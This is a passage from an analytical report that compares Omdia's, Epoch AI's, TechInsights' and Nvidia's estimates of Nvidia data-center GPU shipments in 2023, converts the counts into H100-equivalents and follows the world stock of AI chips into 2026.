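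The third-quarter estimates are closer. Epoch AI's total for the four chips is about 400,000, against Omdia's "nearly half a million". Epoch AI's 90% ranges are 219,080 to 307,406 for the H100, 45,740 to 70,293 for the H800, 42,108 to 71,649 for the A100 and 21,885 to 37,072 for the A800. The upper limits add up to about 486,000, so Omdia's figure is at or just above the most that Epoch AI considers plausible, and all four chips are unlikely to be at their upper limits at once. The merged claim of 500,000 H100s is much further off, at nearly twice Epoch AI's median for that chip.

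Part of the difference may come from the dates covered, since Omdia probably counted August to October. Reversing Epoch AI's conversion gives approximate counts for Nvidia's fiscal quarters.

| Period and chips | Omdia | Epoch AI, calendar quarter | Epoch AI, fiscal quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter, Hopper chips | Over 300,000 | 183,000 | 240,000 |
| Third quarter, all four chips | Nearly 500,000 | 400,000 | 430,000 |
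| Fourth quarter, all four chips | Over 500,000 (forecast) | 466,000 | 485,000 |

If Omdia's figures are for fiscal quarters, the difference in quarter dates accounts for about half of the second-quarter gap and a third of the third-quarter gap. The rest must come from different prices or a different mix of chips.

Omdia was more accurate over a longer period. Its September forecast implied 900,000 H100s for April to December, and Epoch AI's Hopper total for those nine months is about 942,000. But by Epoch AI's count, quarterly shipments rose from 183,000 in the second quarter to 442,000 in the fourth rather than staying flat.

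Omdia's November estimate and Epoch AI's model both start from Nvidia's reported revenue, so agreement between them would not be independent confirmation. They could also share errors. Epoch AI sets sales of the L40 to zero, so its model attributes that revenue to the flagship chips. If Omdia did the same, both counts are too high. The two firms' figures for individual buyers are linked more directly, because Epoch AI uses Omdia's 2024 estimates to help work out which companies own the chips.

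### Nvidia's own total

Jensen Huang's total of 4 million Hopper chips sold outside China through October 2025 is another check on these estimates. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million on the same basis.

This agreement partly results from an adjustment to Epoch AI's price assumptions. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the group fixed an error that had made its prices for 2024 and 2025 too high. The correction raised the count of H100s and H200s (the H100's successor, with more memory) above what Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Epoch AI then increased its price assumptions slightly, which left the total almost unchanged.

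A three-year total is also a weak test of an estimate for a single quarter. Epoch AI's estimate of 259,631 H100s for the third quarter of 2023 is only 6% of its three-year total of 4.3 million. Replacing that estimate with 500,000 would add about 240,000 chips, which is less than the difference between the model's total and Nvidia's rounded figure. The total also excludes A100s and H800s. Comparing estimates with it can reveal only large errors that persist over many quarters, such as the one in Pilz and colleagues' upper limit.

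The disclosure is more useful for checking the price per chip used in a revenue-based count. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of Nvidia's compute revenue to H100s and H200s, or $31,500 for each of the 4 million chips. Huang put the revenue from those chips at $100 billion, or $25,000 each. If he is right, the other $26 billion came from elsewhere, perhaps from server parts, L40s or software. In both cases Nvidia took in about $31,500 of compute revenue per Hopper chip shipped, so dividing compute revenue by $25,000 would overstate the number of chips.

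This is evidence against Omdia's September estimate, which is most plausible if revenue per H100 was around $25,000. Even if Huang rounded down from 4.5 million, revenue per chip would still be $28,000, and Omdia's estimate would then leave almost no revenue for A100s. Revenue per chip could have been lower in 2023 than the three-year average, since the more expensive H200 arrived later, but H100s were scarcest in 2023 and their price fell afterwards.

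The November estimate can still fit, but at a price of $31,500 per Hopper chip, about 200,000 of the half million GPUs would have to be A100s or A800s. Epoch AI's figures imply only about 77,000 such chips for August to October.

### The TechInsights count

TechInsights estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-center GPUs in 2023, over a million more than in 2022, according to Data Center Dynamics. With AMD and Intel included, the total was 3.85 million. The Nvidia figure averages 940,000 a quarter, nearly twice Omdia's November estimate, and is almost three times Epoch AI's 1.29 million for the year.

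TechInsights probably counted many cheaper GPUs. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's GPU shipment volume last year was exposed* (2024) gives Nvidia's revenue from the 3.76 million units as $36.2 billion, or about $9,600 each. Even an A100 cost more than that. The revenue is close to Nvidia's compute revenue for the year, so TechInsights seems to have divided roughly the same revenue among more chips. The extra chips may include the L40 and the A30, which neither Omdia's estimates nor Epoch AI's cover.

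The coverage does not say which GPU models make up the 3.76 million, so one can't use the figure to check Omdia's estimate or convert it to computing power. TechInsights also appears to use more than one definition of the market. Its *Data-Center AI Chip Market* values all data-center AI chips sold in 2023 at $17.7 billion and gives Nvidia 65% of that, about $11.5 billion.

### From chips to computing power

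An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, a figure that Epoch AI uses in an older estimate of companies' computing power. Half a million H100s could therefore perform at most about 5 × 10^20 operations a second (500,000 × 9.89 × 10^14).

That overstates the third-quarter total because some of the chips were A100s. Epoch AI converts different chips to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. The A100 peaks at 624 trillion operations a second and the H100 at about 1,980 trillion, so an A100 or A800 counts as 0.32 of an H100. An H800 counts as a full H100.

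If one chip in five was an A100 or A800, the total is about 430,000 H100-equivalents (400,000 + 100,000 × 0.32). Epoch AI's third-quarter counts come to about 343,000. The table compares these with two other cases, one using the 186,000 A100s that would fit Omdia's total at mid-range prices and the other using Epoch AI's approximate count for August to October.

| Third-quarter count | Chips | H100-equivalents | Peak 16-bit operations a second |
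|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia, if all were H100s | 500,000 | 500,000 | 4.9 × 10^20 |
| Omdia, one in five an A100 or A800 | 500,000 | 430,000 | 4.3 × 10^20 |
| Omdia, 186,000 A100s or A800s | 500,000 | 373,000 | 3.7 × 10^20 |
| Epoch AI, August to October | 430,000 | 380,000 | 3.8 × 10^20 |
| Epoch AI, July to September | 400,000 | 343,000 | 3.4 × 10^20 |

If 186,000 of Omdia's half million chips were A100s, they had almost the same computing power as the 430,000 chips Epoch AI estimated for August to October, despite the difference of 70,000 chips. An A100 had about a third of an H100's computing power and cost about 40% as much, so a given amount of revenue corresponded to a similar amount of computing power whichever chip customers bought.

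For the same reason, a crude calculation from revenue can work well. In its older estimate, Epoch AI assumed that every Nvidia AI chip sold in 2022 was an A100 and every one sold from 2023 onwards was an H100. This gave about 3 million H100-equivalents by mid-2024, while its later, more detailed counts add up to about 2.9 million through July 2024. Revenue is a better starting point than Omdia's chip count for estimating the computing power Nvidia shipped in late 2023, because the mix of chips in Omdia's count is unknown.

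### From one quarter's shipments to a world stock

One quarter's shipments are only part of all existing chips, even in a year of very fast growth. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia add up to about 915,000 H100-equivalents from early 2022 through September 2023, and the third quarter of 2023 accounts for 37% of that total. The dataset excludes chips Nvidia sold before 2022, including the first A100s.

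Epoch AI estimates that Google received about 260,000 of its own chips, called TPUs, in the third quarter of 2023. Most were the small v5e model, equivalent to about a fifth of an H100, so together they amounted to only 51,000 H100-equivalents. Adding Google's chips since late 2022 brings the stock to about 1.04 million. Epoch AI's data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024, so their earlier chips are missing too.

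Installation delays matter most when sales are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that the cloud company CoreWeave reported about three months between delivery and earning money from its hardware in May 2025, and only weeks by late 2025. Building the servers takes additional time. If chips took one quarter to start running in 2023, only those sold by the end of June were working at the end of September. That would be about 640,000 H100-equivalents, 38% less than the total sold by then.

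Epoch AI also estimates that chips typically stay in service for three to six years, so some of the chips in Omdia's estimates could already be out of use. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, reasoning that recent sales are so much larger that the effect on the total is small. This is reasonable for the stock in 2026, but would be less so for an estimate of how many 2023 chips are still running.

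Finally, H100-equivalents measure peak capacity, not work done. Chips may sit idle, and even busy ones fall short of their specifications when memory, software or the connections between chips slow them. Counting peak operations can also understate improvements in useful capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity measured in 8-bit operations had grown 2.6 times.

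### The stock in 2026

Epoch AI now estimates the world's stock of AI chips by adding up sales from each major chip designer. It calculates Nvidia's and AMD's sales from their revenue. It estimates Google's payments to Broadcom, which supplies its TPUs, and divides them by an estimated price per chip. Its figures for Amazon rely mainly on the company's own disclosure, and those for Huawei on analysts' estimates. It believes the chips it doesn't track make up less than 10% of the total. In a separate dataset, Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where the chips went. It puts 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China.

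Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put total sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the dataset launched in January 2026. By May, Epoch AI estimated that designers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Nvidia's shipments in the third quarter of 2023 were less than 2% of that 20 million. About 16 million were running at the end of 2025 if installation took one quarter, or about 12 million if it took two.

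The 12 million is also the number of H100-equivalents sold by mid-2025. Multiplying it by the 2.6-fold annual growth reported in November gives a rough estimate of about 31 million sold by mid-2026.

According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, from a much larger base. Its Nvidia figures do not yet include Rubin, the next generation of chips, because Nvidia had booked no Rubin sales by the end of July 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s, nearly six times Epoch AI's estimate for all of Nvidia's AI chips in the third quarter of 2023.
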